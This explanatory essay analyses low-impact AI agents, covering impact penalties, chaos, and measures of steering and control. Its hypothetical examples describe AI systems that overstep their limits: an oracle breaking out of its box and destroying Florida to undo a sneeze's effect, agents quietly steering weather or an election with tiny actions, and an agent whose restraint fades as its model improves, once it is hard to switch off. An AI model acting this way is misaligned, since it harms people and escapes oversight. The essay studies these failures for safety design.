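# Optimization power versus action size as the source of danger in low-impact AI agents

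## Low-impact agents and the problem that every action changes everything

A low-impact agent is an AI that completes its task while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. The idea comes from AI safety researchers, who worry that a capable system may follow its instructions exactly and still do a lot of damage along the way. It remains a design goal, and most of the work on it is about defining "changing little" precisely enough to build into a machine.

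Two stories usually illustrate the worry. In the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, enchanted brooms fill a cauldron with water, then multiply and keep pouring after it is full. An AI could cause the same flood through sound reasoning. If its score depends only on the probability that the cauldron is full, each extra bucket raises the score slightly, and the score includes no penalty for flooding the floor. In the other story, someone tells an AI to paint all cars pink. The fastest method might be to use microscopic machines that copy themselves and carry paint, but they might keep copying themselves after the last car is painted. A low-impact agent would choose a method that stops when the painting is done.

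Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, doubt that designers can feasibly forbid such outcomes one by one. Their example is a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A penalty for breaking the vase is easy to add, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and no designer can list everything. They suggest that side effects may be similar across very different tasks, so a single general rule against disturbing things could replace a long list of penalties. Designers would also not have to define what is bad, which depends on human values and is hard to write down. Whether "small change" is a simpler concept than "harmless change" is an open question.

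In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a related idea "domesticity". In a passage quoted in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (Danaher, 2014), he says it might be too hard to specify how a superintelligence should behave in the world at large, yet feasible to make it want to act on a small scale, in a narrow setting and by a few kinds of action. The usual example is an "oracle", which only answers questions. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to the book, adds that such an agent might combine well with physical confinement, since it would not want to get out. Danaher cautions that the AI's idea of a small, contained effect has to match the human one. An oracle that wants to be sure of its answers may have a reason to acquire vast computing resources. A later forum post, *Bounded AI might be viable*, still proposes systems with large effects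 inside a chosen domain and none outside it.

### The impact penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the standard form of the agent's objective:

U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task, R measures how much the agent changes the world, and μ sets how much that change counts. The term μR is the impact penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on u but none on R, so that no task score can be high enough to outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact.

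R must compare the world with some baseline. The starting state is a poor choice, as Amodei and colleagues point out, because an agent that is penalized for every departure from it will resist all change, including natural events and other people's actions. Most proposals therefore compare the world after an action with the world that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, which is called the null action. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. Doing nothing must also be defined carefully, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive in any useful sense.

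In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this work, Naiff and Goel (2023) divide the problem into three parts: a default world for comparison, a measure of the difference from that world, and a model the agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. The trouble examined below arises from how the measure and the model interact.

### Chaos and Lorenz's rounding error

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this by accident while running a simplified weather model on an early computer. *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reprints his account. To examine part of a simulation more closely, he stopped the machine, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout, and restarted it. An hour later the computer had simulated about two months of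 weather, and the new figures looked nothing like the old ones.

The cause was rounding, not the faulty vacuum tube Lorenz suspected. According to the American Physical Society (APS), the computer's memory held .506127, but the printout gave .506 to save space, and Lorenz typed in the printed number. The gap between the two runs then doubled about every four days. That rate is consistent with Lorenz's recollection that the resemblance disappeared somewhere in the second month. The initial gap was 0.000127, and twelve doublings, which take 48 days, multiply it by 4,096 to about 0.52, as large as the number itself.

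The Lyapunov exponent is the rate of this growth. If two states start a very small distance d apart, their distance after time t is roughly d·e^(λt), where λ is the exponent. Nearby states separate if λ is positive and draw together if it is negative. *Visual Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2016) shows both in a single equation, which settles down at a growth-rate setting of 2.7 and is chaotic at 3.9. A doubling time of four days corresponds to a λ of about 0.17 per day, or about 19 percent daily growth. The exponent therefore also helps estimate how soon forecasts will fail, as *Blindspots of empiricism in the discovery of chaos theory* (2026) points out. The formula holds only while the gap is small. Growth stops once the two states are about as far apart as any two states the system ordinarily visits.

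Because the growth is exponential, a smaller disturbance delays the divergence but does not prevent it. If Lorenz's rounding error had been a thousand times smaller, the two runs would have diverged about ten doublings, or forty days, later. The real atmosphere may be even less predictable than Lorenz's model. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains Lorenz's 1969 argument that errors in small eddies double faster than errors in whole storms, so each further reduction in the initial error adds less time than the one before. In Palmer's example, a model that forecasts seven days ahead gains three and a half days when its grid becomes twice as fine and another day and three quarters when the grid becomes twice as fine again, but it never gets past fourteen days, however fine the grid. Palmer notes that nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion behave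 this way, though forecasters find the weather predictable for about two weeks on average.

In an example from Naiff and Goel, someone lifts a finger, which moves the air differently and alters the weather. The altered weather delays a conception by a few seconds, so a different child is born, and the history of the world is different from then on.

### How the penalty stops affecting the choice

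Suppose the designers define R as the number of things in the world that end up in a different state because of the action. In the talk slides *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky contrasts how a young agent and a more capable one would apply this rule. The young agent's model has few causal links, so most actions appear to leave most things unchanged. The more capable agent's model includes gravity, by which every particle pulls on every other. Raising an arm moves everything very slightly, and so does switching a single transistor in the agent's own processor, because that shifts electrons. The disturbance spreads to everything in the act's future light cone, the region of space and time that an influence travelling no faster than light can reach. Every available act therefore disturbs the same, maximal number of things, N.

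With R equal to N for every act, the comparison between any two acts a and b becomes

(u(a) − μN) − (u(b) − μN) = u(a) − u(b)

The penalty is still in the objective, at its maximum value, but it no longer affects which action the agent chooses. Raising μ changes nothing, because it multiplies the same number for every action. The only possible exception is the null action, which the penalty can still favour if doing nothing counts as having no impact. The agent then either does nothing or, once μ is low enough for it to act, acts as if there were no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the same danger for anyone who tunes μ by hand. A designer might lower it through a million settings at which the AI does nothing, then reach dangerous behaviour with the next step.

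Yudkowsky's second attempt measures how far things move in place of how many:

R(a) = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(∅)‖

Here xᵢ(a) is the position of particle i after action a, and xᵢ(∅) is its position after the null action. This measure handles gravity well, since raising an arm moves a distant planet immeasurably little and adds almost nothing to the sum. It fails to handle chaos, because after a few weeks even the slightest act leaves the molecules of the atmosphere in an arrangement unrelated to the one that doing nothing would have produced. The distance then levels off, because two unrelated arrangements of the air are already about as different as arrangements of the air ordinarily get. As a result, a cough eventually adds almost as much atmospheric displacement to the sum as a deliberate hurricane does.

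Every action the agent could take, including the innocent ones, displaces a great deal of air relative to the null-action world. The agent therefore incurs no extra penalty by arranging the air to suit itself, which makes the penalty dangerous as well as useless. If a storm over one stretch of coast or a lightning strike on one building would help with its task, the agent could cause it and be penalized no more than for a harmless action. In the words of the slide, it "might as well move oxygen molecules anywhere you want".

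As a toy example, suppose a molecule sits somewhere on a line of length 1, and after the null action its position is random. If its position after the agent's action is also random, the two positions differ by 1/3 on average. If the agent instead moves the molecule to the midpoint, the average difference is only 1/4. Moving every molecule to the midpoint, which would practically never happen by chance, therefore scores as a smaller impact than an action, such as a cough, that leaves their positions random.

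The sum still gives some protection, because bricks do not drift about as air does. A storm that flattens a town moves many things that would otherwise have stayed put, which raises the sum. How much this helps depends on what else the sum includes. Naiff and Goel describe a thought experiment in which an AI works out that its actions have changed the Earth's balance very slightly, but enough to shift the planets' orbits noticeably within a billion years. Killing all of humanity would add almost nothing to a sum that already includes the displaced planets. The agent also has no need to flatten anything if a well-placed, less destructive change in the weather would achieve its goal.

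A distance penalty can give the agent a reason to seek control. Yudkowsky notes that the agent may try to make everything look as though the null action had happened. It might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies when they would have died without the cure. By the same logic, an agent that expects to be penalized for disturbing the weather has a motive to build machinery that keeps the weather as it would have been under the null action.

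### Why testing might not reveal the failure

An agent with a crude world model would pass its tests without deceiving anyone. Suppose its model contains a hundred variables, and that spraying a car pink changes five of them while releasing the self-copying machines changes ninety. The penalty for the machines is then 85μ higher, so the agent picks the spray gun, as its designers hoped. Later the agent learns more physics, its model comes to include everything that both methods disturb, and the difference in penalty falls to zero. The objective is unchanged, but the agent's better predictions have removed the restraint, perhaps at a stage when it is already capable enough to be hard to switch off.

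A model can be very good at prediction and still miss the effects of small changes. Palmer reports a 2023 experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig ran pairs of weather forecasts from slightly different starting states, once with a physics-based model and once with an AI model called Pangu. When they shrank the initial difference by a factor of a thousand, it grew rapidly in the physics-based model but did not grow in the AI model. Palmer explains that errors in the AI model's training data were already as large as they could get at small scales, so the data held no examples of tiny errors growing. The experiment involved no agent or impact penalty, but an agent that calculated R with such a model would wrongly conclude that its small actions don't affect the weather.

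Armstrong and Levinstein say the fundamental challenge of the low-impact approach is that everything an agent does or doesn't do has a physical impact. They propose counting only the changes that the agent could predict beforehand, and one of their examples shows the appeal of this. On the day of a very close election, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast. Partly because of this, the voter chooses Alice, and that vote decides the election. They argue that the breakfast should still count as low impact, because many other small things could have swung such a close election.

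### The claim

In a second version of the story, the AI has a model of the voter good enough to predict that apricots will elect Alice, and it serves them because it wants Alice to win. The breakfast weighs the same, takes the same energy to prepare and has the same result, but few people would call this AI harmless.

The claim under test begins from the difference between sensitivity and steering. Sensitivity means that a small change to an action changes later events, whether or not anyone can say how, and a butterfly has as much of it as an AI. Steering means choosing actions for their expected effects, to make a chosen outcome more likely. It requires a world model and a search for actions that lead toward that outcome.

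Rules that permit any action below some threshold of force, energy or physical change therefore fail, because an agent that knows where to push can steer outcomes with actions small enough to be allowed. The breakfast story isn't enough to support this part of the claim, because chaos magnifies small actions but also makes their results hard to foresee. If no agent could predict well enough to exploit chaos, small actions might be safe.

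Planning limits, on the other hand, might work because they restrict what an agent needs to steer outcomes. They can apply to its world model, how far ahead it counts consequences, its search or its goals. But they might also remove the foresight the agent needs for its task, or fail because nobody can verify from outside how far ahead a system is looking.

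## The difference between affecting an outcome and controlling it

Predicting a hurricane from a sneeze would be much harder for an AI than predicting one voter's reaction to breakfast. Forum users argued about the hurricane case in 2012 under Stuart Armstrong's post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, in which he asked for help turning "reduced impact" into a formula (Armstrong, 2012). In his setup, one AI writes the code for a second AI, and a random event occasionally erases that code before it can run. The penalty compares the futures the first AI expects if the code runs with those it expects if the code is erased.

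The comments soon turned to the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances grow into large ones. The main participants were Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and a forum user called wedrifid. They agreed that a sneeze could change the weather, but disagreed about whether that gives an agent any influence over the weather worth worrying about.

### The sneeze and the hurricane

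Yudkowsky began by pointing out that an AI in a sealed box would still physically disturb the world outside through its transistors, even if its operators sterilized the box before anyone looked inside.

Christiano replied that moving electrons may well have large effects, but that the AI's expectations would hardly change. For almost any statement about the future, the AI would assign nearly the same probability whichever way the electrons had moved. He compared this to a coin he would flip the next day. He argued that nothing he did today would noticeably change the odds of heads, even if he were omniscient.

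Yudkowsky answered with a story. Someone asks an oracle whether a certain Turing machine, an idealized computer running a fixed program, will ever stop. The oracle answers "YES". Seeing the word makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realizes this, and since its objective is to leave the world as it would otherwise have been, it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

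Christiano accepted that the sneeze might be causally connected to the hurricane but denied that it had changed the hurricane's probability. Many other events matter just as much as the sneeze, and some of them are random. He suggested thinking of the hurricane as the exclusive-or (XOR) of a million events.

### The XOR model

The XOR of a list of ones and zeros is 1 if the list contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Changing any single entry adds or removes a one, so it always reverses the result. But someone who sees every entry except one, and has no information about the missing entry, can only guess the result.

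To put numbers on this, let A be a bit (a one or a zero) that the agent chooses, and let B₁ to Bₙ be n other bits that it does not choose. The outcome is

Y = A ⊕ B₁ ⊕ B₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Bₙ

where ⊕ stands for XOR and Y = 1 means that the hurricane strikes. The agent wants to prevent the hurricane. It guesses each of the other bits, with a probability p of getting each one wrong, and then sets A to whatever value would give Y = 0 if all its guesses were right. Two wrong guesses cancel out, so the agent succeeds whenever it makes an even number of mistakes. If the mistakes are independent of one another, its chance of success is

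P = (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2

We can derive this by scoring each guess +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The average score for one guess is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. The product of all n scores is +1 when the number of mistakes is even, in which case the agent succeeds, and −1 when it is odd, in which case it fails. The average of this product is (1 − 2p)ⁿ, which equals the chance of success minus the chance of failure. The formula follows because those two chances add up to 1. With two bits and an error rate of 10 percent, both guesses are right 81 percent of the time and both are wrong 1 percent of the time, so the agent succeeds 82 percent of the time.

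| Other bits (n) | Error rate for each guess (p) | Expected number of mistakes | Chance that the agent gets the outcome it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 50.0000001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In every row, the agent takes the same physical action of setting one bit, and setting that bit the other way would always reverse the outcome. The rows differ only in how much the agent knows about the other bits, which raises its chance of achieving its chosen outcome from 50% to 100%.

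The result depends almost entirely on the expected number of mistakes. An agent that predicts each of a thousand bits with 99.9 percent accuracy still expects to make one mistake, and it does barely better than chance. To reach 91 percent with a million bits, it could make only one error in every ten million guesses. Highly accurate prediction therefore gives the agent almost no control until it expects less than one mistake in total, after which its control rises quickly.

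### Two ways of taking the average

Armstrong's post includes a technical remark that helps separate affecting an outcome from controlling it. Let Y₁ be the outcome if the agent sets its bit to 1, let Y₀ be the outcome if it sets the bit to 0, and let E stand for the average over everything the agent doesn't know. There are two ways to measure the difference the agent's choice makes:

Sensitivity = E|Y₁ − Y₀|

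Control = |E[Y₁] − E[Y₀]|

To compute sensitivity, we first check whether the agent's choice changes the outcome in each possible state of the rest of the world, and then average the results. In the XOR model, the choice always changes the outcome, so sensitivity is 1 regardless of what the agent knows.

To measure control, we average first to get the probability of a hurricane under each choice, then subtract one probability from the other. In the XOR model, the difference is (1 − 2p)ⁿ, which ranges from 1 for an agent that knows every bit to 0 for an agent that is completely ignorant of even one bit.

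Armstrong gives the example of an AI that expects its action to make a hurricane strike a different part of the world but does not know where. One way to calculate impact is to estimate how much the action will change the world, which gives a large number here because the hurricane will probably move. Another is to compare the probability of each outcome with and without the action, which gives a small number because the chance of a hurricane at any given place stays about the same. Armstrong wanted his penalty to use the second calculation because, in a chaotic world, the first is large for every action.

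The same distinction appears in computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if one event had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Interventional questions are about how the odds change when someone brings an event about and leaves everything else to vary as it normally would. The sneeze prevented the hurricane in the counterfactual sense, but it did not change the odds of one. Even in the counterfactual sense the sneeze isn't special, because any of the other million events could equally have reversed the result.

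Yudkowsky's story depends on the oracle "realizing" what the sneeze has done. It might foresee the effect, which would take nearly perfect knowledge of all the other bits. Or it might work out the effect afterwards, which takes no skill in the XOR model. The oracle knows its own answer and can see that no hurricane came. Since changing one bit always reverses the outcome, it can conclude that the other answer would have brought the hurricane.

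An oracle could therefore be certain afterwards that it had changed the weather, even if it had no control over the weather beforehand. If its objective required it to undo every difference it later discovered, it would have a reason to attack Florida. Christiano's version of the penalty avoids this because the penalty depends on what the AI believed when it chose.

### Where the probability is

The user wedrifid thought Christiano was confusing ignorance with a fact about the world. In Yudkowsky's story, the physical state of the universe determines that a hurricane will happen without the sneeze and won't happen with it. The "background probability" of a hurricane, wedrifid wrote, "doesn't exist anywhere except in ignorance". An observer with enough information would be certain of the outcome to which Christiano gave even odds.

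Christiano answered that a very small amount of independent uncertainty about a large number of events is enough for his argument. He added that it didn't matter to him whether the randomness was real or only reflected the AI's uncertainty.

They also disagreed about how much an agent would have to know. If the error rate differs from bit to bit, control becomes a product:

Control = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂) … (1 − 2pₙ)

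Christiano had said that learning one bit is informative only to someone with nearly perfect information about nearly all the others. Wedrifid pointed out that any information at all about every other bit is enough. That is strictly correct, since the product is zero only if one of the guesses is no better than a coin toss. But the product can still be extremely small. If there are a billion bits and the agent guesses each one correctly three times out of four, its control is 2 to the power of minus one billion. Christiano used that figure in the thread and considered "not much" a fair description of it.

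The source of the ignorance matters more than where the probability is. Some of the other bits may already have definite values that the agent hasn't measured. Better instruments and faster computers would lower its error rate on those bits and increase its control. Others may come from quantum events that happen after the agent acts. If those events are truly random, nobody can guess the resulting bits better than chance, and a single such bit in the XOR reduces everyone's control to zero. Christiano believed that realistic chaotic systems normally contain astronomical numbers of such events.

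For a universe without real randomness, he appealed to Yao's XOR lemma, a result from the theory of computation. Roughly, if a predictor with limited computing power makes some mistakes on each of many independent problems, its advantage over random guessing on the XOR of all the answers shrinks towards zero as the number of problems grows. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, similarly argues from chaos theory that a little uncertainty about the starting state makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence, so extra skill at making them stops helping.

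### Chains of events that stay predictable

In the more damaging of wedrifid's replies, which doesn't involve the weather, someone again asks the oracle whether a Turing machine halts, but the machine's design makes the answer equivalent to a proof of a theorem. Unknown to the researchers, the theorem is the missing step towards a new understanding of some detail of applied physics, which would lead to a new technology for producing energy. The oracle knows enough psychology and economics to predict roughly what people would do with that technology. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because it would reveal how important the answer is. The oracle concludes that it must minimize the change it causes, and the story ends with "BOOM!"

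This chain takes a long time but has few uncertain steps. If there are five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about a 33 percent chance of happening. An agent guessing the XOR of a thousand bits, with a 99 percent chance of guessing each bit correctly, beats chance by less than one part in a billion. Human institutions make the chain more predictable because they absorb many small disturbances. A physicist who catches a cold publishes a week later, and if one laboratory overlooks the theorem, another may notice it.

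The effects of the answer also mostly point the same way, since a proof usually makes the technology more likely and rarely makes it less likely. An outcome is easier to control when effects on it are consistent in this way, as an election shows. Suppose 1,000 people each vote for Alice or her opponent by coin toss, and the agent casts one more vote. Its vote decides the election only if the others split 500 to 500, which happens about 2.5 percent of the time, so sensitivity is 0.025. A vote for Alice never makes her lose, so an agent that knows nothing about the other voters can still raise her chance of winning by the full 2.5 percentage points, and its control is also 0.025.

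In the XOR model, the agent's choice matters every time, but it prevents the hurricane in half the cases and causes it in the other half, so an agent that can't tell which case it is in gains nothing. In general, control never exceeds sensitivity, and the two are equal when an action's effects are all in the same direction or when the agent knows enough to tell when the action helps and when it hurts.

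Yudkowsky praised wedrifid's example and added his own, in which the oracle's answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner and the oracle goes to extreme lengths to reunite them. He argued that one predictable effect is enough to refute the hope that all of an AI's side effects will cancel out in its expectations. Christiano's reply relied on a box whose penalty covers only the first hour, before anyone reads the answer. He did not claim that the answer's later effects were unpredictable.

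Neither oracle chose its answer to bring about the technology or the breakup. Each foresaw a consequence, and the penalty then gave it a reason to act on that foresight. An agent can therefore have control over an outcome without steering towards it, until its objective makes that outcome matter.

### How real weather differs from the model

The XOR model exaggerates how often a small action changes a rare event. Suppose a certain city has a 2 percent chance of being struck by a hurricane in a given year, and that a sneeze long beforehand in effect redraws the weather at random. The sneeze then changes whether a hurricane strikes in only about 4 percent of cases (2 × 0.02 × 0.98). Hindsight also becomes less informative, because an oracle that sees no hurricane can conclude only that its other answer would have had a 2 percent chance of bringing one.

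Scientists also disagree about how far the butterfly effect goes. National Geographic (2025) reports that experts differ over what the term means, and that Palmer and a team led by Shen debated it in *Physics Today* in 2024. If some small disturbances die out before they reach the scale of a storm, they don't belong in the XOR, and the agent can neither affect nor control the storm through them.

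Sensitivity may also vary from moment to moment. A commenter on the online post *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that unstable systems are very sensitive at the points where they switch from one pattern of motion to another, and so must be very insensitive elsewhere. This isn't always true, since a system can be sensitive almost everywhere. When the commenter's claim does hold, an agent could watch for the few sensitive moments instead of tracking everything all the time.

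An agent can also influence the weather without predicting any particular storm. Christiano argued that the long-run distribution of outcomes in a chaotic system persists even after large changes to its inputs. That is plausible for changes to the starting state, but changes to the conditions that drive the system could alter that distribution. Warming a stretch of ocean could make strong hurricanes more common there, even if nobody could predict when the next one would form. AI Impacts similarly notes that the statistics of a chaotic motion may stay predictable when the motion itself does not.

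Sensitivity depends only on how events are connected, while control also depends on what the agent knows. An agent can sometimes make up for missing knowledge by acting on more of the world. For example, suppose the agent that faces 1,000 bits with an error rate of 1 percent could hold 990 of them at values of its choosing. It would have to guess only the remaining ten, and its chance of success would rise from almost exactly 50 percent to 91 percent. It could also reach 91 percent by cutting its error rate to 0.01 percent and setting only its own bit. A rule against touching more than one bit would stop the first method and permit the second.

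## Measuring steering in bits

A percentage is enough to describe an agent's control over a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a hurricane strikes. If a storm could come ashore in a thousand different places, a useful measure also has to reflect how small a target the agent hit. Yudkowsky proposed one in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It starts from a ranking of all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences. The score then depends on how likely an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have been without any steering:

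OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Optimization power (OP) is measured in bits. Each extra bit means that the target was half as probable under the base distribution, which is the spread of outcomes expected without any steering.

Suppose a storm could land with equal chance in any of 1,024 regions. If it lands in the agent's favourite region, the chance of an outcome at least that good was 1/1,024, so the score is 10 bits. Landing in the agent's tenth favourite scores about 6.7 bits, and its least favourite scores 0. The storm carries the same energy wherever it lands, so the score doesn't depend on the size of the event.

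The ranking matters because every landing place had a chance of only 1 in 1,024, so an improbable result alone is not evidence of steering. Yudkowsky adds that there is no need to describe a system as having goals when a simpler explanation works, as with a coin that always lands heads. Describing it that way becomes useful when people can predict where the system will end up but not the steps it will take.

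### Luck, goals and the base distribution

An unsteered storm still lands in the favourite region once in 1,024 times and scores 10 bits when it does. Averaged over all 1,024 landing places, an unsteered storm scores about 1.44 bits. The scores of independent events add, so repetition helps to separate luck from steering. Three landings in a row in the favourite region score 30 bits, which would happen by luck about once in a billion attempts.

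Calculating the score also requires knowing the agent's preferences, and an observer can always invent a preference afterwards that fits the outcome. Yudkowsky's remedy is to count the bits needed to describe the goal. Naming one of 1,024 regions takes 10 bits, so after one storm, the claim that somebody wanted it to land where it did saves no bits. If the next storm lands in the same region, the claim has saved 10 bits.

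Even when the ranking is known, a high score can be evidence against an agent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared this to a common mistake with p-values, where people calculate the probability of a result at least this extreme but ignore what the rival hypothesis predicts. Suppose any agent able to steer storms would always reach its favourite region. A storm that lands in the second favourite scores 9 bits, even though the landing shows that no such agent steered it.

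The choice of base distribution can change the score by almost any amount. If half of all storms land in the favourite region anyway, a landing there scores 1 bit instead of 10. Adding 1,024 stretches of desert to the list as equally likely landing places raises the same storm's score from 10 bits to 11. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 forum post, makes the base distribution an explicit part of the definition and suggests using the agent's beliefs about what happens if it takes a default action. One commenter said that finding this distribution is more or less the whole problem. The score can reflect that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert only if somebody has already worked out how hard it is in each place.

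Another commenter objected that an agent's success wouldn't surprise someone who fully understands how it works, so nothing would count as an optimizer. The answer is to calculate how surprising the outcome would be if no optimizer were present. That is reasonable, but it brings back the difficulty of defining the null action. Weather records from before the agent existed might settle this for storms, but there may be no comparable record for an economy that has relied on an agent's advice for years.

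An agent can score bits through force as well as foresight. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. An agent that uses giant machines to push the storm into its favourite region scores the same 10 bits as one that uses a tiny, well-timed disturbance. The score can therefore show that the size of an action is a poor guide to steering, but a high score does not show that the agent planned anything.

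### Rival measures

Yudkowsky's formula depends only on how outcomes are ranked, so it doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* presents alternatives meant to fix this and to give less credit for luck.

The simplest change is to score an action by the average number of bits over all the outcomes it might lead to. A reckless action that happened to succeed then gets credit only in proportion to its chance of succeeding. The average still depends only on how the outcomes are ranked.

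The post's second alternative uses a utility function u, which gives each outcome a numerical value. It compares two sums:

OPᵤ(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_min) over outcomes at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_min) over all outcomes ]

Here p(y) is the base probability of outcome y and u_min is the value of the worst outcome. The score stays the same when the unit or zero point of the values changes, as it should, because both are arbitrary. However, the formula doesn't achieve its purpose. The post argues that second place out of three should earn more when it is nearly as good as first place, but the formula gives second place zero bits however good it is, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum.

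The score also depends on the worst outcome in the list, even if that outcome can never happen. Adding an impossible catastrophe moves the score back towards Yudkowsky's rank-based one, because the differences between the real outcomes become negligible compared with their distance from the catastrophe. This undoes the repair, but not for the reason the post gives, which is that an added catastrophe can push the score as low as one likes.

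John Wentworth's approach assigns each outcome a target probability proportional to 2 to the power of its value. Maximizing average value is then equivalent to minimizing the number of bits needed to describe the outcomes in a code designed for the target probabilities. This takes full account of how good the outcomes are, but it makes one bit equal to one unit of value, so an agent appears to have a hundred times as much optimization power if its values are measured in cents instead of dollars.

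Scott Garrabrant later suggested measuring the smallest change to the base distribution needed for the agent to do at least this well on average. Changes that don't help the agent add nothing to this measure.

These measures can disagree about which of two actions involves more steering. Suppose a storm is equally likely to land in three places, worth 0, 3 and 4 to the agent. One action sends it to the second-best place for certain. Another sends it to the best or the worst place, depending on a coin toss.

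| | Storm left alone | Second-best place for certain | Best or worst place by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value to the agent | 2.33 | 3 | 2 |
| Average rank-based bits | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Average utility-weighted bits | 0.27 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Wentworth's bits, compared with leaving the storm alone | 0 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Garrabrant's bits | 0 | +0.14 | −0.02 |

The rank-based average favours the coin toss, even though the toss leaves the agent worse off than doing nothing. Reaching the best place scores 1.58 bits, while reaching the worst place carries no penalty because no outcome scores below zero. The certain action, which is better for the agent, scores lower than doing nothing. Wentworth's and Garrabrant's measures rank the certain action above the coin toss.

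No rival measure is clearly best, for a mathematical reason. Suppose a measure varies smoothly, does not depend on the unit or zero point of the values, rises whenever average value rises, and is zero when average value stays the same. If it is also an average of scores for individual outcomes, it must be a rescaled version of average value. This result does not apply to Garrabrant's measure because that measure scores whole distributions, not individual outcomes.

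Ranks are also hard to combine when an agent acts over a long period. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that a series of ranks has no meaningful sum. An evaluator can use a single rank from the series, such as the median or the lowest, but deciding which one is another arbitrary choice.

### How much an agent has to know

Control theory offers a firmer result, using entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a system X is

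H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If a storm is equally likely to land in any of 1,024 places, its landing place has 10 bits of entropy. Once the landing place is known, the entropy is zero. Entropy doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so an agent that forces the storm to the place it likes least removes all 10 bits but has an optimization power of zero. An agent that wants the storm to land in one particular place must still remove the uncertainty about where it will land.

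In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd compared blind control, in which the controller acts without observing the system, with feedback control, in which it observes first. They proved that

ΔH_feedback ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C)

The first two terms are the entropy that each kind of control can remove. I(X;C) is the information that the controller C has gathered about the system, measured by how much its observations reduce the uncertainty about X. Each bit therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy than blind control could.

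Their fuller paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a proof that also explains the result. Once a controller has taken its reading, it is like a blind controller facing a smaller range of possibilities. The reading reduces the entropy by I(X;C) on average, and the action that follows can remove no more entropy than the best blind action could.

Suppose an island's coast is divided into 1,024 equal regions, and an agent can shift a storm's landing place around the coast by any number of regions. If the agent knows nothing about where the storm is heading, moving the storm leaves all 1,024 regions equally likely. If it has 3 bits of information, which narrow the original landing place to a stretch of 128 regions, it can make the storm land in any 128-region stretch it chooses. It needs all 10 bits to choose a single region with certainty.

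Touchette and Lloyd's example is a single bit that the controller can either flip or leave alone. Flipping a random bit leaves it random, but a controller that reads the bit first can always set it to 0. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the reading is wrong 10 percent of the time, the reading carries 0.53 bits of information, and the controller can remove the same amount of entropy.

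The theorem gives an upper limit, and an agent may fall far short of it. In the XOR model of the hurricane, an agent that guesses each of 100 other bits with 99 percent accuracy has about 92 bits of information about them. But it has only about 0.013 bits of information about whether its own bit should be 0 or 1, which gives it a 57 percent chance of success.

Blind control can still reduce uncertainty. A hand brake brings a car to rest whatever its speed, without measuring that speed. A barrier that channels every storm into the same bay would work the same way. The theorem therefore allows steering through actions that bring many starting states to the same end, as well as steering that relies on information. Restricting an agent's knowledge limits only the steering that relies on information.

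In a chaotic system, blind control may be unable to remove any entropy, because every available action lets nearby states spread apart. Touchette and Lloyd simulated this with a single chaotic equation. At a setting where uncertainty grew by about 0.59 bits per step, a controller had to gather at least that much information at every step to stop the growth. In simulations with about 10,000 runs per condition, the spread of the controlled states never fell below the theorem's limit, and with one type of sensor it came close to that limit.

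Other researchers have extended the result. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports a similar limit for physical systems under repeated feedback. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) describes an extension that replaces entropy with a broad class of cost functions, so the theory can account for the controller's goal.

### A password worth a million bits

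Users of an AI safety forum asked a similar-sounding question about how many more bits of optimization an agent can perform if it observes one more bit. The initial conjecture was at most one.

Another measure of an agent's optimization power is how much an onlooker could learn about its randomly assigned goal by looking at the outcome. By this measure, an agent with 10 bits of power can reliably produce any of 1,024 distinguishable outcomes on request.

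The conjecture is false. One counterexample is a machine that accepts a 50-bit password and a message of one million bits. It outputs the message if the password is right and all zeros if it is wrong. An agent that doesn't know the password has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of guessing it, so it can pass on only about a billionth of a bit on average. An agent that has observed the password can pass on all one million bits, so 50 bits of observation have increased optimization by about a million bits.

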